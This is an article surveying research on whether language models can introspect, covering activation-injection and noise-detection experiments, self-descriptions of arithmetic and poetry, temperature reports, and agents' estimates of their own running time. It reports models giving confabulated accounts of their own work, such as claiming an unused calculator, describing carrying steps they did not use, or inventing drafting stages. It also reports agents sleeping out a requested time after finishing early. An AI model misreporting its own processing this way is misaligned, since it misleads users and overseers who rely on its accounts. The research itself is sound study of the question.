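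Some of Lederman and Mahowald's controls also weaken the case for detection. At many injection layers, models said yes as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when asked about themselves. Even at a layer where this did not happen, Qwen claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes to the real question more often than to any of these control questions, so some sensitivity remains after correcting for false agreement, but less than the raw rate suggests.

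Singh and colleagues tested whether models that detect injections into their activations can distinguish them from manipulations of the input text. According to the summary by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, the models could not do so reliably. A model that reports something unusual may therefore have detected a real change without being able to tell whether it was in its activations or its input. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not run this test on the signal they found.

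### A signal that weakens before the output

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also looked at where in the network the "yes" appears. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output table to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the network ended there. After an injection, "yes" began to gain probability around layer 48, several layers above the injection, approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, and dropped steeply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found the same pattern in their larger models, in trials where the model then denied any injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in sham runs.

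This method requires caution because intermediate layers were never trained to feed the output table. Lederman and Mahowald checked whether injection raises the ratio regardless of the question, and found that it lowered the ratio for ordinary questions whose answer is "no".

Macar and colleagues propose a mechanism for the drop. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' description of that work, features in the later layers of Gemma3-27B produce "no" by default, and features in earlier layers switch this default off when they respond to an injection. Training a model to refuse requests seems to strengthen the default. When Macar and colleagues removed the activation directions that drive refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The gap between the two rates grew from 10.8 to 56.5 percentage points, so the model's answers distinguished injections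 better and it was not just saying yes more often. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have not tested whether the same features cause the drop in their model.

### Locating noise

When a model reports a concept injected into its activations, it may only be repeating what the vector pushed it to say. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using perturbations that have no meaning. Dropout sets a random fraction p of the activations to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average unchanged. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each activation. The researchers showed a model two sentences, applied one of these perturbations in every layer while it processed one of them, and asked it which sentence had been perturbed.

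When the perturbation was strong enough, all eight models (8 to 36 billion parameters) reached about 80% accuracy or more, compared with 50% by chance, and most reached 100%.

Within a middle range of perturbation strengths, the models did not simply pick the perturbed sentence whatever the question. The researchers perturbed one of two sentences on different topics and asked an easy question about their content, such as which was about animals. Always picking the perturbed sentence would have scored 50%, but the models scored above 95% and could still locate the perturbation. For most models, the measured probabilities did not support another explanation, that perturbation makes a sentence less probable to the model and the model picks the less probable one. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the models may track how far the activations stray from their usual range, but they did not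 test this.

The same models did less well when they saw a single sentence and had to say whether it had been perturbed. When it hadn't been, no model said yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest perturbation strength, most said yes at least 66% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise, and for five of the eight the rate rose smoothly with strength. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 31B and Olmo 3.1 32B did worse. Olmo rarely said yes, even though it had located the perturbations almost perfectly. The researchers traced part of this to the stage of its training that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. After that stage, the model said no more often to any question without a clear answer, including whether a coin had landed on heads. Testing Olmo with only the yes-or-no question would have missed its ability to locate perturbations.

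Identifying which perturbation had been applied was much harder. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B named both dropout and noise correctly more often as the perturbations grew stronger, and the answers depended heavily on which label a model favored by default. Offered "dropout" and "noise", Qwen3-32B said "dropout" nearly every time and named even the strongest noise correctly in only 14.5% of trials. With the synonyms "masking" and "jitter", that figure rose to 86.7%. None of 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced a similar pattern, so the words' meanings seem to matter. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that a simple outside classifier could easily separate dropout from noise, but they cannot explain how the models connect the difference to the right words.

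### A large null result

Ferrara reached the opposite conclusion from over 78,000 measurements on eight open models of 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. None of them reliably reported more changes on altered trials than on matched sham runs. In the largest experiment, with 11,216 pairs of trials, the AUROC was about 0.5007, which by the formula above means 1.4 extra "yes" answers in a thousand. Ferrara also calculated that the data allow an advantage of at most 0.15 percentage points of AUROC. This limit is more informative than the usual finding of "no significant difference", which may only mean that the experiment was too small.

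Only two of the eight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, took part in the large experiment, so the precise result applies only to them. There are between 10 and 88 pairs for each of five other models, partly because many answers were unusable. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, for example, often reached its token limit before it finished reasoning. Even in the large experiment, counting unusable answers as "no detection" instead of dropping them moved d′ from 0.004 to −0.122, though neither value is evidence that the models detected the changes.

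Ferrara trained linear probes on the activations to test whether they contained any sign of the change for a model to report. On held-out cases, the probes distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral-7B, where chance is 50%. At the layers tested above the intervention, they made no errors on 48 cases. Ferrara also fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5-7B to report perturbations, and it answered all 200 trials correctly, which shows that the test can register true reports.

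Qwen2.5-7B always reported that nothing had changed, but its stated confidence in this answer averaged 0.858 on sham runs and 0.620 on altered ones. Stated confidence separates the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.647. Ferrara considers this result established, though it rests on 190 reports and is the largest of eight estimates, with no correction for picking the largest. A disturbance that makes all of the model's output less steady could also lower its stated confidence without the model having detected a change.

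Another of Ferrara's comparisons fits poorly with the main result. When Ferrara added random perturbations as a control, seven of the eight models reported a change more often than they did after the targeted intervention. GLM-4-9B reported a change on 38.0% of the random trials, compared with 6.7% of the targeted ones and 4 of 88 sham runs. Ferrara treats this as a reaction to general disturbance and warns that the trials are not matched in pairs. But a random perturbation also changes the model's computation, and by these figures GLM-4-9B reported a change more often than false alarms would explain. Fornasiere and colleagues found something similar with noise.

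The kind of intervention may matter too. In the large experiment, Ferrara varied the intervention's strength by multiplying the activation by a factor. Because of normalisation, this change in size affects later blocks only indirectly, whereas noise immediately changes the vector's direction. If Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B have learned to track vector size, their answers here did not reflect it.

### Where the perturbation enters

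Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, help explain why models report such changes almost perfectly in some studies and not at all in others. They used OLMo 3 32B, which has published weights from every stage of training. They added a vector to the model's activations on one of nine numbered sentences, and the model had to give that sentence's number. On the same trials, a linear probe predicted the number from the activations at the position where the model was about to answer. Chance accuracy was 11.1%.

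With a vector four times as long as a typical residual stream, added at layer 0, the results were as follows.

| Stage of training | Linear probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 37.2% | – |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, an outsider could read the trace in the model almost perfectly, but the model's answers were no better than guesses, which is the same state that Ferrara describes. By the end of pretraining, it had learned to answer without any training on perturbations. Fornasiere and colleagues found a similar order in Olmo 3.1, which could answer easy questions about two sentences well before it could identify which one they had perturbed.

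Rubin and colleagues then moved the injection from layer 0 to layer 6, at the same relative strength, and the released model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%. The model has 64 layers, so a shortage of remaining layers cannot explain the drop. The probe's accuracy fell less, from 99.1% to 83.1%, so the trace had become somewhat harder to read and the model had become much worse at using it. Hahami and colleagues had earlier reported 88% on a similar task with Llama 3.1 8B, injecting at layer 2. Rubin and colleagues estimate that the vector in that study was about twice as long as a typical residual stream. Whether a study that tests only one layer finds a strong or weak ability can therefore depend on which layer it chooses.

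In a second set of experiments on three models, Ferrara moved the intervention through six depths from layer 8 to layer 31, and tried attention heads as well as the residual stream. Results were always near chance, so the location of the injection does not explain everything. The type of question, however, changed little. Ferrara asked whether anything had changed, which the model can answer only by comparing its activations with what they would normally have been. Rubin, Fornasiere and their colleagues get their best results when the model can compare sentences within one prompt. Ferrara did also ask *where* the change was, but the answer had to be a layer number, and in 967 of 1,184 trials the model responded that it could not name one.

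Hahami and colleagues switched to asking models which sentence had received the injection because they had found that injection can push a model towards answering "yes". The two tasks also seem to draw on different abilities. Models can locate perturbations by the end of pretraining, whereas Macar and colleagues found that the ability to say whether a concept has been injected emerges only in later training.

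Locating a sentence may not demand much. Even before training, the probe did better than the 11.3% that Rubin and colleagues got when they shuffled its labels. They also gave three networks with random weights a list of sentences with no question attached, and injected a vector eight times the typical length into one sentence. A probe could identify the altered sentence 31.5% of the time directly after the list and 21.5% of the time 256 tokens later. When they blocked attention to the altered sentence, this information disappeared. So the architecture spreads the information without training, and the trained model adds the step of turning it into a number. A model can learn this step without gaining any general ability to inspect its computation. The probe's success also doesn't show that the model bases its answer on the same features.

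### Tampering and ordinary load

Most of these perturbations are far outside what a model encounters in normal use. A vector four times as long as the whole residual stream is a large disturbance, and even the weaker dropout and noise affected every layer. Lindsey suggests that a model may detect injections because some part of it responds when activations differ from what the context predicts. A long multiplication is harder for the model but causes no such difference, because the activations are the ones its weights normally produce for that text. An anomaly detector would therefore have nothing to detect, and a model could pass every test above without being able to say which of two ordinary problems was harder for it.

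Ferrara acknowledges that the design supports conclusions about unperturbed computation only indirectly. It is hard to do better with the same method, because a sham run works by keeping the text fixed while the activations change, and two problems of different difficulty also differ in their text.

In one experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. When he also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations *before* that word, the model more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it. Injecting the vector after the word had no such effect. The model therefore seems to compare the word with cached states from before it appeared, including some trace of what it had been about to say. This would be useful outside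 the laboratory, where people who try to manipulate a model sometimes write part of its reply.

The effect was strongest slightly over halfway up the network, while the layer that had worked best for naming injected concepts had no effect. Lindsey takes this as a sign that models have several narrow mechanisms and no general view of their own state. The mechanism in this experiment compares a word with an earlier prediction. The experiment did not test whether models can report the entropy of that prediction.

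## How models describe their processing without measuring it

In everyday use, people ask a model how it wrote a poem or worked out a sum, and it gives a fluent answer, often with several steps. It can do this without measuring its own processing, because its training data contain many descriptions of how people, and more recently AI systems, do such work, and its context contains the finished poem or sum. Any description that fits both will look like an account of how the model did the work.

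### Explaining a poem

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model wrote six lines in rhyming couplets and then listed six stages of work, from brainstorming to revision. According to the list, the model had jotted down phrases such as "gentle giants", chosen an AABB rhyme scheme and read the poem aloud several times.

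The model had no means of reading aloud, and this version did not generate any reasoning before its answer, so there was no draft to revise. It could have produced such a list without any information about how the network computed the poem. A request to describe a creative process makes a writer's account the likely continuation, and writers' accounts tend to run from first ideas to final changes, which gives the model its stages. It can fill in each stage by attending to the poem, putting the trumpeting in the fourth line under "sound" and the couplets under "rhyme". Every sentence the model adds also becomes part of the context, so once it has mentioned first ideas, it is likely to mention a revision.

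Some of the list is true, such as the AABB rhyme scheme, but anyone can see that by reading the poem. Comșa and Shanahan also consider a charitable reading, in which "thinking about the key characteristics of elephants" refers to activations that represent those characteristics. They still don't count the list as introspection, because they find it far more plausible that the model was imitating human self-reports than that its internal states caused the description.

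They also point out that a model can take over another model's conversation and continue as if it had been there from the start. If someone gave the elephant poem to a different model as its own earlier reply, that model could produce the same six stages without having written any of the poem.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

For the poem, nobody compared the description with the computation. Li Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, recount a case where a team at Anthropic did. In 2025, the team traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They looked for features, which are patterns in the activations that respond to something recognisable, and worked out which features influence which others.

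Researchers found that a language model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into one for a sum near 92. The other path finds the exact last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 lead to an entry in a kind of memorised addition table, which gives a sum ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

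The team then asked the model how it had got its answer, and it described the method that children learn at school.

| | Traced circuit | Model's description |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | Looks up that 6 and 9 give a final 5 | Adds 6 + 9 = 15 and carries the 1 |
| Rest of the number | Estimates that the sum is near 92 | Adds 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 |
| Order | Both paths in parallel | One column after the other |

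The two columns match only where both combine 6 and 9 to get the final 5. The description gives a correct way to add 36 and 59, but the model used a different one. The researchers attribute the mismatch to how a model acquires the two abilities. It learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, whereas training shapes the circuit that adds according to how that circuit affects the model's predictions. The model also uses the same table entry for 6 and 9 outside explicit arithmetic, to help predict the year in a citation from the journal's volume number.

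The model's descriptions are sometimes accurate. When it had to round down 5 × √0.64, the steps it gave matched the traced computation. When it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it could not work out directly, it claimed to have used a calculator it did not have, and the trace suggested that it had guessed. A reader with only the text could rule out the calculator, but could not tell that the square root explanation was accurate and the sum explanation was not, because both describe a sensible method and reach the right answer.

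The addition example is a single sum on a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times. The tracing method also captures only part of the computation, so it could have missed a weak carrying mechanism. Other evidence suggests that models do arithmetic in unfamiliar ways. According to a summary by the research institute IAIFI, MIT researchers found that language models represent numbers as helices when they add, but this finding does not cover how the models describe their arithmetic. Current reasoning models may also write out the carrying steps before they answer. If those steps remain in the context, a later description can repeat them and be accurate about the written part of the work.

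### Accurate reports that bypass the state

A true report can also have nothing to do with the state it names. Morris and Plunkett call this causal bypassing. Suppose some cause, such as the prompt or a round of fine-tuning, puts the model into a state and the model then reports that state. There are two ways this could happen:

cause → state → report

state ← cause → report

A model's report on its processing may depend on the state it describes, or the same cause may produce the state and the report separately. The reports are correct on every ordinary trial in both cases, so accuracy cannot distinguish them. An experimenter has to change the state while leaving the cause alone. If the report stays the same when it should have changed, it does not depend on the state.

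A model asked whether a long proof took more work than a greeting will probably say yes. The request for a proof leads to a long computation, but the word "proof" is also enough to make "more work" a likely answer. The answer would therefore be correct even if the model had no information about its computation.

Fine-tuning can produce the same pattern in a less obvious way. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give randomly chosen weights to the different features of a decision. The models could then report these weights accurately, and the controls made it unlikely that the models had inferred them from the input. But Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been reporting stored knowledge about themselves instead of monitoring the decision as they made it. One could test this by altering the decision weights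 during a single forward pass, without further training, and checking whether the reported weights change to match.

The risk-seeking models mentioned earlier raise a similar doubt. Bozoukov and colleagues, cited by Lederman and Mahowald, found that a single vector, specific to the trained tendency, can capture how such self-descriptions arise. If that vector makes both risky choices and talk of risk more likely, the model can describe its tendency correctly without observing any of its choices.

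### Guessing the sampling temperature

Sampling temperature affects what a model reports about that setting, but it does so through text that anyone can read. Researchers disagree about whether such a report is introspection.

Temperature T changes how the model's scores for the next token become probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

where zᵢ is the score of token i. If there are only two candidates and one leads by 2 points, it has a probability of 98% at T = 0.5 but only 79% at T = 1.5. A high temperature therefore gives unlikely words a better chance. Because the division by T happens after the last layer, the model can learn about the setting only from the words that come out.

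When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its temperature, it usually replied that it didn't have one. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At 1.5, it produced a sentence about "relentless hordes" and "love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high".

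Comșa and Shanahan define an introspective report as one that accurately describes an internal state and is causally linked to it. The temperature reports meet this definition because the temperature setting affects the style of the sentence, and the model reasons from that style to its answer. They call this a minimal form of introspection and compare it to philosophical accounts in which people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's. They were illustrating a concept and did not measure accuracy, but they note that the model was sometimes wrong.

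In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song and colleagues object with an example. A researcher takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person reads it and correctly says they have a fever. Their body temperature caused the reading and the reading caused the report, but few people would call that introspection, since anyone in the room could have read the thermometer.

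Song and colleagues require the process behind a report to be more reliable than any process that a third party without special knowledge could run using the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with the weights and enough computing power could recover almost any internal state, so almost no report would qualify without it.

They tested the temperature reports in two ways, using GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. First, they varied the style of the requested sentence and raised the temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Whatever the setting was, every model nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence. The subject of the sentence had a smaller effect. Three of the four models reported a high temperature more often for unicorns or murlocs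 (creatures from a video game) than for elephants.

In the second test, each model read sentences that it or another model had written at clearly low or clearly high temperatures, and judged whether the temperature had been low or high. It was also told what the writer had been asked for. Models that reflected on a sentence they had just written were no more accurate than other models reading the same sentence, and neither did better than chance.

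These results create two problems for the claim that the models introspect. The reports are no more accurate than chance, so they fail even Comșa and Shanahan's definition, which requires accuracy. A better model might meet that definition, because temperature does affect style, but to satisfy Song and colleagues it would also have to judge its temperature better than an outside reader can. Comșa and Shanahan point out that the reasoning could take place in a monologue hidden from the user. Song and colleagues reply that this makes no difference, because a third party can still prompt the model for a text and judge the temperature from it in the same way.

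Someone who wants to know a model's processing load has reason to prefer the stricter definition, because if a report fails it, a second model could produce the same report by reading the transcript. Inferences from text can still be useful. Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model could estimate its uncertainty by generating several answers and checking how similar they are. This might work well, but an outside program could do it too.

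### Labels computed from activations

To rule out guesses from public information, an experimenter can ask about a quantity that exists only inside the model. Ji-An and colleagues tried to do this in the labelling experiment described earlier. To get the label for a sentence, they ran it through one of several Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, averaged the activations at one layer over its tokens, and applied the rule

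label = 1 if v · h̄ > t, otherwise 0

where h̄ is the average, v is a direction in the activations and t is a cut-off. The model saw labelled examples but no explanation of what the labels meant. The sentences described actions that were morally acceptable or not, such as telling a crying baby that one loves her or that one hates her.

The model was most accurate when v was the direction that separated moral from immoral sentences. It was less accurate with principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them, and its accuracy fell as the components explained less of the variation. Even its best accuracy was well below what an ideal observer of the activations could have achieved. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor a small part of their activations, which they call a "metacognitive space".

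The same pattern would appear if the models were only reading the sentences. Whether an action is moral is clear from the text, and the largest principal components may well follow its topic or style. Singh and colleagues tested this explanation with two controls. Classifiers given only word embeddings matched the models, and the models' accuracy collapsed when the labels came from an arbitrary direction, obtained by training the probe on shuffled moral labels.

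The collapse is the weaker evidence, because a model might have access to a few important directions but not to an arbitrary one, much as a person can report being hungry but not the activity of a random set of neurons. The matching classifiers are stronger evidence. They show that the original experiment could not determine whether the models used only the text, though they don't prove that the models did.

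Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues on conflicts between what a model has learned and information in its prompt, such as a false statement that the capital of France is Rome. That study measured how strongly each answer was represented inside the model, sorted the values into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group. Llama 3 70B was right 46% and 54% of the time on two versions of the measure. Classifiers given only the embeddings of the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", with no sign of a conflict, scored 50% and 55%. The classifiers had a training set drawn from 450 examples, while the model was given 30, but their scores still show that the two names alone can predict the measured internal conflict about as well as the model did.

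Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models can control their activations. When told to imitate one of the labels, the models wrote sentences whose activations moved in the right direction. But different words produce different activations, so a model can do this by writing about a kind act, for example. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) removed this option by making four Llama and Qwen models repeat the same sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, a probe scored the model's activations from 0 to 100. The model was shown the score and had to raise it without being told what it measured.

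The score could reward positive sentiment, reward negative sentiment or be random. In the main example, the activations drifted towards positive sentiment in all three cases, so the drift was not a response to the feedback. Across all models and datasets, Aoki and colleagues found some statistically significant effects, but they were small and inconsistent. The probes averaged only 73.1% accuracy, which made the feedback noisy, and a model might be able to report a state it can't control. Still, most of the apparent control disappeared once the words were fixed.

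### Ratings that follow an internal state

Ratings provide better evidence that models can report something. In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had small models hold 40 ten-turn conversations about everyday topics with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. They tested wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity by asking the model at each turn to rate, for example, its happiness from 0 to 9. They then compared the rating with a probe's measurement of the matching direction in the activations during the previous reply, before the model saw the question.

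If the model simply gave its most probable digit, it repeated the same one or few numbers throughout. Martorell and Bianchi therefore calculated an expected rating from the probabilities of all ten digits:

E = Σ i · P(i), for i from 0 to 9

Suppose the model gives 7 a probability of 0.9 and 8 a probability of 0.1 at one turn, and 0.6 and 0.4 at another. It prints "7" both times, but the expected rating rises from 7.1 to 7.4. In Llama 3.2 3B, these expected ratings had rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 with the probe, where 1 would mean that the ratings and the probe ranked all the turns in the same order. The ratings explained 12% to 54% of the variation, depending on the concept. In the best case with Llama 3.1 8B, they explained about 93%.

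The correlation alone could be a case of bypassing, since a pleasant conversation might raise both the activation and the rating. But when Martorell and Bianchi replayed the conversations while pushing the activations along the probe's direction, the ratings moved with them, so the reports depend on the activations. Even so, a push towards "happy" could make a high number more likely without the model representing the activation as a state of its own, just as an injected concept can make its own name more likely. A user who sees only the printed digit gets almost none of this information.

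Models also have some ability to anticipate their own decisions. Naphade and colleagues had GPT-5.2 reason about moral dilemmas and recorded how often it chose each option. They then asked it to predict, without reasoning, what it would eventually choose. These predictions matched the reasoned choices more closely than its immediate decisions did. Naphade and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has access to its later behaviour. Their analysis of Qwen3-32B is also consistent with a more modest explanation. Asking for a prediction made that model spread its attention more widely over the dilemma, which may have led to a more considered answer without requiring any access to its own reasoning.

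The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes introspection on internal states as highly dependent on context, for reasons researchers do not yet fully understand. Training data contain a great deal of human testimony about happiness and moral choices, but little about vector sizes or expert routing.

### Effort as an instruction

*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to addressing processing load. It argues that models have internal variables for six aspects of their situation, including perceived risk, the model's assessment of its own ability, and what it calls computational effort.

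To find the effort variable, researchers put one of two instructions before the same mathematics question. One told the model to answer immediately with only the final answer, and the other told it to take its time and show all its reasoning. A linear probe then distinguished the two cases from the activations at the last token of the prompt, with an accuracy of 68% in the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, 88% in Qwen3-14B and 100% in Qwen3-30B.

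At the last token of the prompt, the model has not yet done any of the work the instruction is about, so the probe detects a request for effort. In Qwen3-30B, the probe was already perfect after the first layer, before the model could compute much beyond the wording. Li and colleagues suggest that early layers encode surface features of the task and only deeper layers encode metacognitive states, so by their account this result would reflect surface features.

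The researchers offer two arguments that the variable reflects more than the wording. First, most of the probes also worked on factual questions from a different test. But the researchers put the same kinds of instruction before those questions, so a probe that only detected instructions would also have worked. The second argument is stronger. When they added the effort direction to the activations of Qwen3-30B, its answers became 28% shorter and its accuracy on mathematics questions rose from 81% to 88%. The direction therefore influences how much the model writes, and so how much computation it goes on to use.

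A model can have a setting for short answers without any record of the tokens or operations it has used, just as a driver can press the accelerator without a speedometer. If asked about its effort, the model could perhaps report the setting. To show that it was reporting the work done, an experimenter would have to keep the instruction the same, vary the amount of computation, and see whether its report changed.

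## How well models estimate their own time and token use

People who run models as agents want to know how long a task will take and what it will cost, and they often ask the model. Its answer can be in seconds or in tokens, which are related by

seconds ≈ tokens × seconds per token + time spent waiting for tools and servers

The number of tokens depends largely on what the model does, but the time each token takes depends on the chip, the other requests in the batch and the provider's settings. Garikaparthi notes that some providers now offer the same model at different speeds.

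A model's estimate also depends on when it is asked. Before a task, the model has only the task description and information about similar work. During the task, it can also use the text so far, and afterwards it can use the whole transcript, or whatever part the server has kept. A model may therefore estimate a duration well afterwards without having sensed any time passing.

### Forecasting seconds before a task

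Garikaparthi asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, which ranged from a "hello world" program to essays and logic puzzles, and then timed them. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.11 times the actual duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.60 times. Garikaparthi writes in the abstract that estimates overshoot by four to seven times, but this is true only of the two OpenAI models. The median estimates of the two open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, were 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual duration, so they usually guessed too low. A few very high guesses raised their mean estimates to 1.48 and 2.66 times the actual duration.

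GPT-5's estimates correlated with the actual durations (r = 0.55), as did GPT-4o's (r = 0.35), but the open models' estimates showed no reliable correlation. A model can achieve a correlation like GPT-5's by recognising which tasks need long answers, without any information about its own speed. Garikaparthi therefore asked the models which task would take longer in each of 26 pairs, chosen so that such cues would not give the answer. In 11 pairs, the task labelled as harder took less time. GPT-5 got only 2 of these right, which Garikaparthi takes as evidence that it estimates duration from apparent difficulty.

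The sample of eleven pairs is very small. Random guessing would give two or fewer correct answers 3.3% of the time, and with four models tested, the chance that at least one would do this badly by luck is about 12%. The other three models got five or six pairs right. GPT-5's two correct answers are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 2% and 52%. In four of the pairs, the durations differed by less than 8%, which left little difference for a model to detect. GPT-5 may well rely on apparent difficulty, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

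*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer models on longer work. It ran each model on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, including science questions, programming and automated research. Each model ran in its maker's harness: Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. Each agent forecast its time in minutes, then did the task in a separate session with no time limit. The paper measures errors as factors, so forecasts of 20 minutes and 5 minutes are both off by a factor of 2 if the run takes 10. The typical factor (the geometric mean) was 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol. Most forecasts were too high: 63% of Fable's, 66% of Astra's and 83% of Sol's.

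Sol's forecasts were about three times too long on average, so dividing them all by three would remove much of the error. Dividing by a constant would do little for Fable and Astra, because their forecasts were only 1.3 and 1.4 times too long on average and most of their error varies from task to task.

Averages can be misleading. In an earlier part of the same project, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to rebuild existing programs from scratch, and both forecast roughly an hour and a half for most of them. Opus took 85 minutes on average and GPT-5.5 took 17.5, so the same habitual answer made Opus look well calibrated and GPT-5.5 about four times too pessimistic. Neither could predict which of its runs would be long. The three newer agents do this much better, with forecasts that grow almost in proportion to the time they need.

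### Keeping to a requested time

In their largest experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told models to work on each task for a set time, from one minute to 60 hours. Across 1,991 runs, Fable typically missed the requested time by a factor of 2.86, Sol by 1.77 and Astra by 1.18. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%.

All three agents could check a clock. Claude Code and Codex let a model run commands that return the time, and the experimenters supplied a clock for the question-answering tasks, where the agents had no other tools. Astra's figure of 1.18 therefore measures how well it uses a clock. When Astra had to forecast its own running time, its typical error was a factor of 2.9.

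Fable can far exceed a requested time when it doesn't check the clock. Asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it thought for ten minutes before its first check, wrote that it was checking to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes. On hard questions like this one, it counted the requested time from its first clock reading and ignored the time already spent. By then it had produced thousands of tokens, enough to infer that much more than a minute had passed, but it did not use them to estimate the time.

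The requested working time also had little effect on how long Fable worked. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Fable worked 1.9 times as long, compared with 5.0 times for Sol and 12.1 times for Astra. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko repeated some of the tasks with Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code, and most of the difference between the models remained.

An agent can also end its run on time without working for the whole period. In 14 of 158 Astra runs with readable transcripts, the agent appeared to finish its work early and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. It can do this without knowing how long its own processing takes, because the time is measured by a clock.

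### Recalling how long a task took

After each task, Garikaparthi again asked the models for its duration, without giving them any timing information. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 for tasks that had taken 19. The errors were larger and less consistent on six tasks with several steps and tools. Four of these took GPT-4o about ten minutes each, but it afterwards estimated 30 seconds or less. GPT-5's estimates ranged from 0.4 to 28 times the actual durations.

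The agents in AgentTime estimated task durations much better when their transcripts contained traces of time, such as dates in file listings or a test program's note that it had finished in 2.34 seconds. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took 23 finished tasks per agent and asked how long each had taken, removing information in stages. It made little difference whether the agent continued the original session or the model was given a replay of the transcript. This fits the architecture, since a model that reads the same text again computes nearly the same activations. When they removed timestamps and other time cues, the typical error grew about fivefold for Sol, 2.5-fold for Astra and 1.9-fold for Fable.

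This table compares the typical errors, each expressed as a factor where 1 means no error. The values marked "about" for recall with time cues are calculated from the reported increases.

| What the agent had to do | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast its time before the task | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Work for a requested time, with a clock | 2.86 | 1.77 | 1.18 |
| Recall its time, with time cues in the transcript | about 1.4 | 1.07 | about 1.0 |
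| Recall its time, without time cues | about 2.6 | 5.38 | about 2.6 |
| The same, leaving out science questions | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Most of Sol's and Astra's error without time cues (last row) comes from ten short science questions. The stage that removed the time cues also removed the models' encrypted reasoning. Reasoning probably takes up most of the time when a model answers a question without tools, so the models had lost the main evidence of how much they had written as well as the timestamps. On the other tasks, the transcript still listed the steps, and Astra's typical error was only a factor of 1.4.

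A model may be able to make a decent estimate of its running time just by counting the visible events in its transcript. In a preliminary study of 200 runs per harness, that count had a correlation of 0.91 with running time in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex. The correlations for the agents' own recollections were slightly lower, at 0.86 and 0.48. Without time cues, Astra gave no number in 29 of 46 answers until the experimenters asked again for its best guess, which suggests that it detected the problem to some degree. Sol always gave a number and had the largest errors.

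Models can infer time from the length of a text. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, call this the Token-Time Hypothesis. They showed six models 300 pairs of chatbot answers of very different lengths, told them that one system had written both answers at a constant speed, and asked which had taken longer. The models were right 67% to 92% of the time, and 93% to 100% of the time when the prompt included token counts.

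Wang and colleagues had language models read finished answers by other systems, so the models had no passage of time to perceive, although the paper concludes that they can perceive it. A person counting words would do just as well. A more informative version of the test added timestamps showing that the longer answer had taken less time. With token counts also in the prompt, Qwen-2.5-7B followed the timestamps in only 12.9% of cases, while the reasoning model QwQ-32B did so in 99.1%. A weaker model may therefore keep relying on length even when given the time.

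### Forecasting and tracking tokens

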